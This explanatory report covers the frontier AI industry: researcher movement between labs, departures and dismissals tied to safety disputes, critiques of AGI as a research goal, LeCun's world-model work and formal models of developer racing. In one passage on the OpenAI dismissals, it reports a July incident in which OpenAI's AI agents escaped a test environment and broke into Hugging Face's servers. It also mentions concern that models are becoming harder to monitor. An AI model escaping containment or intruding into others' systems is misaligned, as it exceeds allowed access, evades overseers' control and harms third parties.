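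Zeki's hires per departure are more recent but mix retention with growth. A company that doubles in size every year will have many hires for each departure even if people leave at an ordinary rate. The two can be separated roughly. If a company makes r hires for each departure and its staff grows by a fraction g in a year, then

departures ÷ staff at the start of the year = g ÷ (r − 1)

For Anthropic this gives 1.52 ÷ 21, or about 7%, and for OpenAI 0.97 ÷ 4.7, or about 21%. These results are approximate because the growth rates are averages since 2022, while the ratios are for 2025. Still, faster hiring alone doesn't appear to explain Anthropic's advantage over OpenAI.

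SignalFire found that OpenAI's engineers were eight times as likely to leave for Anthropic as Anthropic's were to leave for OpenAI. The ratio for DeepMind was almost 11 to 1, according to Fortune (2025). If SignalFire did not adjust for company size, these ratios exaggerate Anthropic's appeal, because a larger employer has more people to lose.

By 2026 researchers were still moving in the same direction, but Meta had become an important destination. Of the people who left DeepMind in the twelve months before Zeki's study, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. DeepMind's hires per departure fell from about twelve in the second quarter of 2023 to two in the latest figures. Specialists in language models and related systems made up 19.2% of those leaving and 15.6% of those arriving. Zeki reported this as a net loss, but with two arrivals for each departure, DeepMind would have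 gained about 31 such specialists for every 19 it lost. Its problem may be the seniority of the people leaving, since a new hire can't replace Shazeer's knowledge of Gemini.

### Why developers pay so much, and why people still leave

Relatively few people have helped run the largest training projects, because only a few companies can afford them. A published paper describes the method that worked, but someone who was there also remembers which settings ruined a run, which shortcuts failed at larger scale, and what the early signs of trouble looked like. A competitor would need months of experiments and a lot of chips to learn all this on its own.

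When such a person moves from a leading developer to one that is behind, the gap between the two narrows, because the new employer learns from the earlier failures without having to repeat them. California, where most of the American developers are based, won't enforce most agreements that stop an employee from joining a competitor, but companies can still sue over trade secrets. Apple is suing OpenAI, which employs more than 400 former Apple staff, and alleges that OpenAI used Apple's internal code names to get confidential information from applicants, according to Axios.

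Researchers told Axios that, besides pay, they care about access to compute, influence over what the company builds and freedom to pursue their own approach. Zuckerberg said in 2025 that Meta's recruits wanted as few people as possible reporting to them and as many chips as possible. Each additional researcher needs hardware for experiments, which leaves less for the others, so hiring many people can make a company less attractive to the researchers it most wants. TBD Lab's small size may therefore have helped Meta recruit.

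Google lost people despite having more chips than almost anyone, partly because it changed what they worked on. A former DeepMind engineer told Nolan that those who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research lab, "and suddenly they were asked to build products for Google." Researchers who think another company is closer to AGI also have a reason to move there that a raise can't fully offset.

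Shared belief in a mission helps a company keep its researchers, and Anthropic has relied on it. When Meta made its offers in 2025, Dario Amodei refused to match them. He argued on a podcast, in remarks summarised by OODAloop, that matching them would be unfair to equally talented colleagues whom Meta hadn't approached. A company can take that position only if most of its staff have a reason to stay besides salary.

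That advantage may weaken as Anthropic grows richer. Axios reported, citing one unnamed person familiar with the matter, that Amodei was worried about new staff coming for the money and not the mission. The worry is reasonable. While Anthropic was small and its prospects uncertain, joining it was a sign that someone believed in the mission. Once its shares were likely to make employees wealthy, managers could no longer tell believers from people who wanted a good investment. The retention figures are open to the same doubt, because employees had a financial reason to stay until the listing.

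Some researchers also want to be paid soon because they expect AI to take over part of their work. According to Axios, they think their knowledge will be scarce for only a short time. Success in Weng's reported job at OpenAI would shorten that time for everyone, which gives researchers who believe in RSI an unusual reason to accept the highest offer now.

### Research and engineering become one job

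Tulloch's new work at Anthropic would once have counted as engineering. Companies used to separate the scientists who devised methods from the engineers who implemented them, but that division has largely broken down at frontier developers. *The AI Roles Continuum* (Piskala, 2026), a review of job advertisements and company descriptions, notes that Anthropic gives its researchers and engineers the same title, "Member of Technical Staff", and says its engineers are often first authors on its papers. DeepMind advertises for research engineers who can design algorithms as well as build software. One new research scientist at Meta said their interview was essentially a standard software engineering one.

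The size of the models explains much of this. Developers train a large model on thousands of chips at once. Often, each chip computes adjustments from its own portion of the data, and then all the chips must combine their results before continuing. If they spend too long waiting for each other, an engineer might speed up the communication between them. A researcher might instead change the training method so that the chips combine results less often, and correct for the errors this causes. Piskala uses a similar example to show why someone who understands both solutions is valuable.

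A researcher who can't write software for large clusters can't easily test an idea at the scale where it matters. Someone else has to run the test, and that person will notice things the researcher doesn't. Job advertisements are better evidence of what employers want than of what their staff do, but hiring data are consistent with the advertisements. SignalFire found that research engineers' share of engineering jobs had grown by 28% since ChatGPT appeared.

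This change favours large developers. They value someone who has kept a huge training run going more than an academic with a clever theory, and people mostly learn to do that by working at one of a few companies. The change also helps explain why Meta looked for recruits at its rivals while cutting jobs at FAIR.

### Leaving over safety

Other people have left because they thought their employer was moving too fast. Steven Adler, a safety researcher, announced in January 2025 that he had left OpenAI after four years, and called the race to AGI "a very risky gamble, with huge downside". *Another OpenAI researcher quits* (Nolan, 2025) reports his argument that even a lab that wants to be responsible faces competitors who might cut corners to catch up, which pushes every lab to speed up. On the day of Adler's announcement, Altman said OpenAI would bring some releases forward because of DeepSeek's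 new model.

Several of Adler's colleagues had left before him. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's superalignment team with Sutskever, complained when he left in 2024 that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Daniel Kokotajlo, a former employee and critic of the company, estimated in August 2024 that nearly half of the staff who worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had gone. If he was roughly right, OpenAI was losing these people faster than its staff in general, about a third of whom left within two years.

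Anthropic has lost people for similar reasons. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher there, said he was leaving because he did not want to contribute to a race between Anthropic and OpenAI. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote in a post quoted in *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly replied that Coxon was right about the danger. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best but added that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

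Hubinger stayed anyway, reasoning that the work will go on without him and that he can do more about it from inside. Anthropic makes a similar case for its own existence. Coxon answers that a skilled employee also helps the company go faster. Both can be right about their own jobs, because someone who studies alignment speeds up the race less than someone who trains models. But if the most worried people leave, those who remain will be less inclined to object, and the company may speed up without anyone deciding that it should.

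### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, shortly before the news became public on 1 October 2026. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate a July incident in which OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently.

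OpenAI said that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that an investigation had found the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company described a pattern of misconduct to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, but gave no specifics and did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face investigation.

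The researchers gave more detail in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* (Korbak, Wang and Balesni), and in their own posts. Korbak says OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang says OpenAI told her it fired her for accessing an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her that access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked. She says that when she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she told the company within minutes. Balesni believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. They deny leaking a story to The Information about whether OpenAI's newest models were becoming harder to monitor.

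The two accounts conflict most directly over the rules. OpenAI says its policies are clear, but Korbak and colleagues write that the company was still developing the policies for the Hugging Face investigation while the work was under way. Outsiders can't settle this without seeing the policies and the messages. Both sides could be partly right if the researchers broke a written rule that OpenAI had not previously enforced.

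Earlier disputes at OpenAI followed a similar course. In 2024 it fired two researchers, including Leopold Aschenbrenner of its safety staff, for allegedly leaking information, Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*. In January 2026 it dismissed a safety executive who had opposed the planned erotic chats. According to KFGO, OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she called "absolutely false". Even if every dismissal was justified, employees who see colleagues go without learning exactly what they did may avoid raising a concern or calling an outside evaluator. These cases don't show that OpenAI punishes dissent, since any large employer sometimes has to dismiss people.

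Competition for researchers makes this harder to fix. A developer whose staff can join a rival next week has good reason to guard its methods. But Balesni's job included working with other companies on a shared commitment to keep models' written reasoning readable, so that people can check what the models are doing. This required him to talk to people outside OpenAI about how its models work, and according to the letter, he removed sensitive details first. A rule strict enough to stop know-how from leaking to competitors will also prohibit some of the conversations that safety work requires.

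## The objection to making AGI the goal of research

Adler and Coxon left their jobs because they thought developers were pursuing AGI too fast, but other critics think AGI is a poor goal at any speed. In February 2025, sixteen researchers from universities, non-profits and companies, including two at Google, urged the field to abandon that goal in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025). They argue that a single, disputed goal makes it harder for researchers to choose good goals, and they describe six traps that it makes worse. They don't argue that AGI is impossible.

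### Six traps

The illusion of consensus arises when people use the same word and assume they have the same aim. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both say they are working towards AGI, but a system could meet one company's definition and not the other's. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object that the term hides this disagreement. They don't object to disagreement itself, which they consider useful in debates about privacy and fairness.

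A vague goal also "supercharges" bad science, because a claim is hard to refute when its terms are undefined. In 2022, for example, Fei and colleagues took a model's ability to link objects with a wider visual scene as evidence of "imagination". To test that claim, they would have had to define human imagination and say what result would show that the model lacked it.

Researchers presume value-neutrality when they treat a choice about what matters as purely technical. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite as an example "universal intelligence", a measure that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed in 2007. The measure scores an agent on how well it achieves goals across every environment a computer could simulate, with more weight given to simpler environments. Because nurses work in a very complex environment, skill at nursing would hardly affect the score, even though the measure looks like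 neutral mathematics.

In a goal lottery, luck or incentives determine what a field works on. For decades, most researchers neglected deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, while companies invested in expert systems, which follow handwritten rules. Deep learning revived in the 2010s partly because chips that do many calculations at once had become widely available. The computer scientist Sara Hooker called this a hardware lottery.

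Generality debt is named after technical debt, the extra work that programmers create for themselves later by taking shortcuts. A developer that promises a tool for everything can put off deciding what the tool is for. Engineers normally test a product under the conditions in which people will use it, but a system meant for any environment has no standard test conditions.

Normalized exclusion means leaving out experts from other fields and the people the technology will affect. For example, OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly agreed in private to define AGI by profits, even though they expected it to change everyone's life.

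Most of these problems are older than the current enthusiasm for AGI, and Blili-Hamelin and colleagues claim only that it makes them worse. They argue more convincingly that the problems exist than that AGI makes them worse, because they don't compare AGI research with AI research that has other goals.

Of the six traps, generality debt best matches what developers did later. OpenAI and DeepMind have both shifted scientific work from separate projects towards their general models. Such a model may serve scientists very well, but nobody can tell whether it does until someone specifies what it must do for them.

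### Three recommendations

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend that researchers state specific goals, pursue many goals by many methods, and let more people help choose them. DeepMind's AlphaFold project, with its blind test, is a good example of research with a specific goal, although they don't use this example.

The call for many goals and methods would require more from developers. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues suggest dividing compute more evenly among lines of research instead of investing most of it in AGI. The third recommendation would bring users, data annotators, experts in other disciplines and people affected by the results into decisions about what to study.

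Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also consider the reply that the field could keep AGI as its goal and define it better, as Morris and colleagues had tried to do in 2023 with a scale modelled on the levels of driving automation. They concede that they can't rule out a version of the goal that avoids the traps, but they think the word has become too closely tied to hype. They add that a single unifying goal conflicts with pluralism even if it is well defined. The ten faculties that Burnell and colleagues proposed in 2026 therefore address the objection that AGI is vague, but not the objection that a single goal conflicts with pluralism.

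If the field insists on one overarching goal, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues would choose "supporting and benefiting human beings". This is even vaguer than AGI, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind already use nearly the same words in their mission statements. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues reply that researchers have established ways to check whether a technology helps particular people, such as patients. That is true, but it supports choosing specific goals and gives little support to the general one.

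### Seven companies and one benchmark

A small episode from 2024 shows how a shared target can change what companies work on. In 2019, the researcher François Chollet published a set of visual puzzles, now called ARC-AGI, to test whether a program can handle unfamiliar problems. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, and the solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, so practice shouldn't help much. Two people who tried the hidden puzzles scored 97% and 98%, while the best program at the start of 2024 scored 33%.

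That June the organisers offered $600,000 to the first team to reach 85%. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025), in *ARC Prize 2024*, report that 1,430 teams entered and that the best score rose to 55.5%. They had expected interest from academics and large labs, but were surprised that well-funded start-ups changed their research plans to beat the benchmark. They knew of at least seven efforts by organisations with more than $1 million in funding, and named Basis AI, Tufa Labs, Agemo and Symbolica. The organisers doubted that their smaller prizes meant much to such companies, so the start-ups probably wanted recognition or believed that the puzzles measured progress towards AGI.

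Their belief was only partly right. Chollet and colleagues pooled all the entries from a 2020 contest and found that the programs had together solved 49% of the hidden puzzles by trying huge numbers of simple rules, a method that has little to do with general intelligence. Over four contests, teams had also received about 10,000 scores on the same 100 puzzles, and each score revealed a little about the answers. Chollet and colleagues disclosed both flaws and planned a replacement. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues were already sceptical of ARC because they thought it had tried to counter uniformity but had become one more leaderboard.

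Still, teams in the contest used different methods. Some had a language model write programs to solve each puzzle. Others used test-time training, in which a model trains briefly on a puzzle's examples before answering. The best entries combined the two approaches because each solved different puzzles. The organisers gave separate prizes for new ideas and required winners to publish their code, which helped methods spread. Frontier developers also share a target, but they keep most of their methods secret.

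### Jerry Tworek's objection from inside

Tworek joined OpenAI in 2019 and worked on its first reasoning model, o1. In Core Memory's *He Left OpenAI To Think Bigger* (2026), a podcast interview recorded days after he announced his departure, he said the large AI companies had become conservative. He thinks they all improve the same transformer technology and sell products that most users can't tell apart. The Decoder's *OpenAI's former top researcher says Google caught up because OpenAI stumbled* summarises the three causes he gave.

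One pressure on frontier AI developers is the need to show strength constantly. A company needs a better model every few months to keep its users and justify what it spends on chips. An idea that might take three years, or might never work, can't help with the next release.

Team boundaries are another obstacle. As OpenAI grew, it gave each team a defined area, and work across areas became hard to organise. A new network design, for example, would need help from the people responsible for pretraining, reinforcement learning (RL) and serving customers, who all have their own deadlines.

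Tworek also blames pay, which he calls "pretty crazy these days". Researchers who earn that much don't want to risk their jobs, so they choose projects that will show results soon. They have more reason to be careful if leaving early would cost them millions in unvested shares than if they already own the shares. OpenAI reportedly dropped a waiting period for new employees' shares, which The Decoder thought might encourage more risk-taking.

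These causes come from competition, rapid growth and a shortage of experienced researchers, not from the goal of AGI, and all three would remain if every developer stopped using the term. Tworek wants to build AGI and thinks it will probably arrive by 2029. He wants more variety in research because he doubts that current methods are enough. He considers continual learning, in which a model keeps learning from what it encounters after release, one of the last missing pieces.

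OpenAI's research is more varied than Tworek's criticism suggests. In Core Memory's *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025), OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, discussed ranking about 300 internal projects. But the number of projects matters less than how much compute the unusual ones receive. If managers rank every project on one list when chips are scarce, a project with a small chance of a large success will tend to receive less than one that reliably improves the next model.

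Tworek's new company, Core Automation, is developing learning algorithms beyond pretraining and RL, as well as designs meant to scale better than transformers. It also aims to become "the most automated AI lab in the world", according to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek launches Core Automation to build the most automated*. Tworek is the most prominent critic of uniformity to have left OpenAI, but he has chosen the same first task as OpenAI, automating AI research.

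### Why Yann LeCun left Meta

LeCun left Meta for personal and scientific reasons. After the company's reorganisation in 2025 he reported to Alexandr Wang, who he thought had no research experience. "You don't tell a researcher what to do," he told the Financial Times, in an interview covered by The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. He called Meta's new recruits "completely LLM-pilled", meaning they had put all their faith in large language models, which he considers a dead end on the way to superintelligence. He complained that product teams had ignored his group's new ideas in favour of safe and proven ones.

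*A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg had supported LeCun's own research, but that Meta's priority became catching up with rivals on language models. FAIR was in trouble before Wang arrived. Former employees told Fortune (2025) that it had been "dying a slow death" as Meta favoured commercial teams. These accounts support Tworek's view that competition narrows research. Meta had adopted the AGI goal well before it cut FAIR.

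LeCun also dislikes the term AGI. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he says human intelligence isn't general, since evolution fitted it to what our species needed, and a $30 gadget can beat most people at chess. He nonetheless expects machines to match people in every field eventually. He therefore agrees with Blili-Hamelin and colleagues about the term but doesn't object to the goal.

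LeCun's company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, is trying to build world models that learn mainly from video and sensor data. A language model can assign a probability to every possible next word because the vocabulary is finite, but nobody can do this for every possible next frame of a video. When a glass falls off a table, a useful model should predict that the glass will break. It can't predict where each splinter will land, and LeCun thinks trying to do so is wasted effort.

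He proposes a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, which makes its predictions about summaries instead of pixels. One network, the encoder, turns a frame into a list of numbers that leaves out unpredictable details. A second network, the predictor, uses that summary and a possible action to predict the summary of what comes next. Training adjusts both networks to reduce the error:

error = distance between predictor(summary now, action) and summary next

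The error would also be zero if the encoder gave every frame the same summary, but the predictions would then be useless. Researchers call this collapse, and LeCun says preventing it is the main difficulty. A trained model can plan by trying out sequences of actions on its summaries and choosing the one that ends closest to a desired state. LeCun says a pure language model doesn't search for an answer this way. Newer reasoning models generate many attempts and pick the best, which he calls a primitive form of search.

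AMI raised $1.03 billion at a $3.5 billion valuation, according to Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun's New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). It had about a dozen employees at the time, Fortune (2026) reported. In September, an AMI executive said the company was still in a "research and building phase", according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026).

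The scientific evidence for LeCun's approach is promising but thin. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reported that papers from his circle in May had strengthened the theory behind JEPA and also shown that current models are brittle. According to Cadot's *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM ne* (2026), LeCun and Randall Balestriero reported in October that a small model represented the world better than a language model 660 times its size. This is evidence that size isn't the only factor in how well a model represents its surroundings. It doesn't show that the small model could write software or prove a theorem, which language models now do well.

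### What concentration has achieved

The best reply to all these critics is that concentrating compute worked. From 2023 to 2026, developers put most of their compute into scaling language models and training them with RL, and the same few methods improved programming, reasoning and research assistance together. OpenAI gave mathematics a low priority, yet its models still made large advances in it. If the field had spread its compute evenly, as the critics advised, it would have funded a separate mathematics group and might well have made less progress in mathematics.

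But mathematics is unusually well suited to RL because a computer can check a proof. The results are therefore weaker evidence about nursing, or about experiments that take years, than about other problems whose answers a machine can verify.

OpenAI's former leaders disagree about how far the current methods will go. In Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*, Bob McGrew, who used to run the company's research, takes the view in the title. If he is right, trying a wider variety of approaches would mostly waste chips. Tworek thinks important pieces are still missing. LeCun told an audience at Brown University that the industry's bet on language models reaching human-level intelligence was "complete BS" (Brown University, 2026). Tworek and LeCun have since needed investors to accept their view, which the large developers need investors to reject.

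Defenders of the AGI goal can also say that a vague aim does no harm if the steps towards it are measurable. Pretraining loss is among the most precise measures in the field, and it can be calculated without defining AGI. The larger goal still helps managers choose between measures, as when Zaremba closed OpenAI's robotics team. Without some larger aim, he would have had no reason to prefer progress in language to progress with robot hands.

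The reply is weaker when a developer sets its own milestone and judges whether it has met it, as OpenAI did with its "research intern", because a milestone can guide research only if it is possible to miss it.

### Who pays for the neglected directions

Research can remain pluralistic without every company studying everything, because new companies can take up what the large ones drop. Investors call the new companies that try to build frontier AI "neolabs". Hooker, who co-founded the neolab Adaption Labs, told Fortune (2026) that most labs won't quadruple the size of their models each year because the current design is becoming saturated. According to The Decoder, Flapping Airplanes raised $180 million to find ways of learning from far less data, since it estimates that people need 100,000 to 1,000,000 times less than current models. In August Core Automation was seeking up to $500 million,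 Axios (2026) reported, and it had attracted staff from Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

These sums are large for young companies but small by the industry's standards. AMI, Flapping Airplanes and Adaption Labs (which raised $50 million) have together raised about $1.26 billion, roughly an eighth of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure for research and development in the first half of 2026. Safe Superintelligence, which also looks for ideas beyond scaling, has raised about six times as much as the three combined.

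New companies also have trouble keeping their staff. Fortune took the departures from Thinking Machines Lab, which had raised about $2 billion, as a sign of how hard it is for new labs to compete with established ones.

LeCun recalls that within eighteen months of the first papers showing that deep learning improved speech recognition, basically every mobile speech recogniser used a neural network. If the industry still changes direction that quickly, a few well-funded groups pursuing other approaches may be enough to limit the damage if everyone else is wrong. But deep learning survived years of neglect because a few scientists kept working on it. Universities could afford those experiments, but they now have only a fraction of the compute that companies use.

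### Imitation, merit and luck

The largest developers have converged on most of the basic choices, and most of the alternatives come from small companies.

| Research choice | Common practice at the largest developers | Who tries something else |
|---|---|---|
| Design of the network | Transformers | Core Automation is looking for a design that scales better |
| Source of learning | Mainly text and code, then RL | AMI Labs uses video and sensor data; Flapping Airplanes wants far less data |
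| Learning after release | The model's weights stay fixed | Core Automation and Adaption Labs work on continual learning |
| First work to automate | Programming and AI research | AMI Labs has explored manufacturing and medicine |
| World models | A side project at Google and OpenAI | AMI Labs and World Labs make them their main work |

The developers still differ in other ways. Google pays for a wider range of research than its rivals, and DeepSeek has put more effort into designs that save memory and chips. These differences matter, but they mostly concern how much to spend on the same technology and how to run it cheaply.

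The AGI goal by itself doesn't explain the convergence. DeepMind and Sutskever have both pursued quite different research programmes with the same aim. Google and Meta narrowed their research after falling behind. OpenAI is the exception, because it turned to scaling before it had products or much commercial competition. Its leaders combined the goal with a belief about how to reach it, and their success then gave other developers an approach to copy.

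A method that companies copy from their rivals can still have merit. Anthropic's progress seems to have sped up after it adopted large-scale RL for reasoning, as OpenAI had done, and Meta recovered after rebuilding its AI work to resemble that of its rivals. Both companies would probably have gained less if they had merely been following a fashion.

A company with a different aim is a better test, because it has less reason to copy a chatbot. Fei-Fei Li's company, World Labs, builds models of three-dimensional space for film-makers, game designers and robots. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) describes its latest model as a transformer whose performance improves with more training compute. The model also generates full images and video, which LeCun considers the wrong way to learn about the world. World Labs arrived at much the same method as the developers of language models while working on a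 different problem, which suggests that the method is good.

The transformer could also have won the hardware lottery. It suits chips that do many calculations at once, and thousands of engineers have spent years improving the software that runs it. A new design has to compete with all that work as well as with the idea behind the transformer. Losing an early comparison therefore doesn't show that a design is worse, just as the success of expert systems didn't show that neural networks had no future.

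To separate merit from luck, someone would have to develop an alternative to the transformer with comparable resources. The final training run may no longer be the obstacle, since AMI could probably pay for several runs as large as those behind most of Anthropic's 2026 models. But the experiments before that run appear to cost much more, and no company with an alternative has a budget for them close to Anthropic's.

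## How rivalry changes the speed a developer chooses: models and an experiment

Racing means developing faster than one would without rivals. The companies' history shows executives reacting to rivals, but nobody can observe how fast OpenAI would have worked if Google and Anthropic had not existed. In a mathematical model, a researcher can remove the competitors and solve the same problem again. The results depend heavily on the assumptions, and models differ on whether developers should know more about each other's progress and whether greater danger makes them slow down.

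### Trading safety for the lead

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models n teams that are each trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

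A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care which team succeeds, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that the teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own. If they all choose the same level of safety, each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers s by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than letting a rival win. But it would have won some of the time anyway, and in those cases it has added ε to the chance of disaster, at an expected cost of ε/n. The teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

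s × e ÷ μ = 1 ÷ n, so s = μ ÷ (e × n)

If this value exceeds 1, the teams take every precaution. More teams and more enmity reduce safety. A larger μ increases it, because a team gains little by dropping precautions when skill decides the race.

Teams behave differently when they know more. The table shows results from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues for μ = 1, where dropping every precaution advances a team by the full gap between the worst and best possible teams.

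| Chance of disaster | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Knowing more about capabilities makes disaster more likely because teams can see when cutting safety would help them win. A team that knows it is weak can win only by cutting safety, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has to cut safety to stay ahead. Adding teams usually increases the danger too, except when capability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, extra teams make it more likely that a strong team wins, and strong teams don't need to cut safety. At μ = 4 and enmity 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of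 disaster slightly, from 4.7% to 4.0%.

OpenAI's promise in its Charter to help a careful rival finish was in effect a promise of low enmity. In this model, such a promise is valuable if the other teams make it too, because halving the enmity between two ignorant teams eliminates the danger.

However, the teams choose only once, so they can't respond to what a rival does. Information about a rival can lead them to take less care, but they can't use it to check whether the rival has kept a bargain. They also choose how careful to be rather than how fast to go.

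### How long the work takes

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three developers whose main choice is speed. They go through a takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate the engineering side of machine learning and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer spends a fixed 5% of its compute on safety research, chooses a constant research share x to spend on making models more capable, and uses the rest to serve customers.

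Total compute doubles every six months whatever the developers do. Progress depends on research compute raised to the power ε = 0.5, so a developer needs four times the research compute to progress twice as fast. A developer with a constant research share therefore doubles its research capacity every twelve months, a growth rate of γ = ln 2 ÷ 12 per month. More capable models also speed up research, but equally for fast and slow developers at the same level of capability.

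Crossing the takeoff period thus requires the same total of research capacity, added up over the months, at any speed. Gan equates the total for a developer with share x to the total for one at full speed, which uses x₀ = 50% and takes T₀ = 18 months. This gives the arrival time T(x):

e^(γT(x)) = 1 + (x₀ ÷ x)^ε × (e^(γT₀) − 1)

At full speed, e^(γT₀) is 2^1.5, or 2.83, so the last bracket equals 1.83. Halving the research share to 25% multiplies the bracket by √2, giving 2.59. Adding 1 gives 3.59, so the arrival time is 12 × log₂(3.59), or 22.1 months. Halving the research share delays arrival by only about four months because new chips keep arriving, and the slower developer does the later work with more of them. A developer that wants to slow down substantially has to cut its research share drastically.

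### How much danger a month of delay removes

The catastrophe in this model is a loss of control over AI that pursues goals its developers didn't intend. Its hazard, meaning the rate at which it occurs at a given moment, is

hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × pace of progress] × e^(−S)

F is the level of capability and S is the stock of safety knowledge. The first term is the danger of having a model of that capability in use, and the second is the danger of training a stronger one whose properties nobody knows yet. Safety knowledge reduces both, and a year of safety research cuts all later hazards to about 36% of what they would have been.

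A developer that slows down therefore reaches each level of capability with more safety knowledge, but it also stays longer at each level, exposed to the danger of the models it already has. With Gan's numbers, the added knowledge lowers the risk more than the longer exposure raises it. Adding up the hazard over the whole period gives a total H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). At full speed H is 1.39, which makes the probability 75%. From that point, one month of delay would lower H by about 0.083.

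In this model, the case for slowing down depends entirely on the assumption that safety research produces useful knowledge during the delay. If it produced none, delay would only lengthen the exposure to risk, and neither the developers nor a regulator would want to delay.

### Why three developers hurry

In the model, a catastrophe at any of the three developers wipes out all of them. If they survive, each keeps the value of its business, and one also wins a prize for commercial leadership. Arriving early improves a developer's chance of winning the prize but doesn't guarantee it. Each month of head start multiplies its odds of beating a given rival by e^κ, where κ is 0.075. A developer that arrives a year ahead of both rivals has a 55% chance of winning, compared with one third if all three arrive at the same time.

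A developer that arrives one month earlier gains 2.75% of its expected payoff, of which 0.25% comes from getting its money sooner and 2.5% from a better chance of winning the prize. The extra danger falls on all three companies, but the developer counts only its own loss, much as a factory ignores the smoke that blows onto its neighbours. Gan calls this the hazard externality. The developer keeps speeding up until its own loss equals its gain, at which point the total harm to the three companies is 8.25%, three times that gain.

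A common rule would set one research share for every developer. Nobody would gain on anyone else, so the prize would no longer reward speed, and whoever chose the share to suit all three would count the whole harm. Writing V for the hazard that one more month of delay removes, the stopping points are

racing: V = N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

common rule: V = r

where N is the number of developers, r is the monthly discount rate (0.25%) and π is the prize's share of everything the developers stand to gain (one half). Racing developers accept a month of delay only if it removes about 33 times as much hazard as would justify the delay under a common rule.

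| Situation | Research share | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four developers racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two developers racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three under a common rule that may add at most a year | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Three competing for a prize that doesn't depend on speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
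| Three under an unrestricted common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |

Gan chose the common rule in the last row to maximise the three companies' combined payoff, ignoring any harm to the public. If such companies could bind themselves to this rule, they would take almost four times as long out of self-interest.

The 69-month figure depends heavily on compute growth. Compute that doubles every six months grows about 2,900-fold in that time, so 0.06% of the final amount is more than three times the compute a racing developer used for research at the start. Investors seem unlikely to keep paying for this growth if the companies go years without a much better model to sell. If they stopped, a developer devoting the same share of its compute to research would take far longer to finish.

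### How much of the hurry comes from the prize

Gan measures each force by removing it. Removing the prize for speed first lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. If the developers first take into account the harm to their rivals, the probability falls to 33%, and removing the prize afterwards closes only 39% of the original gap. Averaged over the two orders, removing the prize closes 65% of the gap.

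The order in which the two forces are removed matters because they multiply each other. A developer that counts a third of the harm is three times as responsive to every private gain from speed, including a better chance at the prize. The prize also matters less when the danger is smaller. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, removing the prize closes 69% of the gap when done first and 20% when done second, an average of 44%.

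These percentages don't come from data on companies. The 18 months, the 75% and the number of developers come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing developers spend 50% of their compute on research and chose κ to match. Of the 8.3% that this requires, impatience for profits and the hazard externality account for 0.75 percentage points, so the contest for the prize has to supply the other 7.5.

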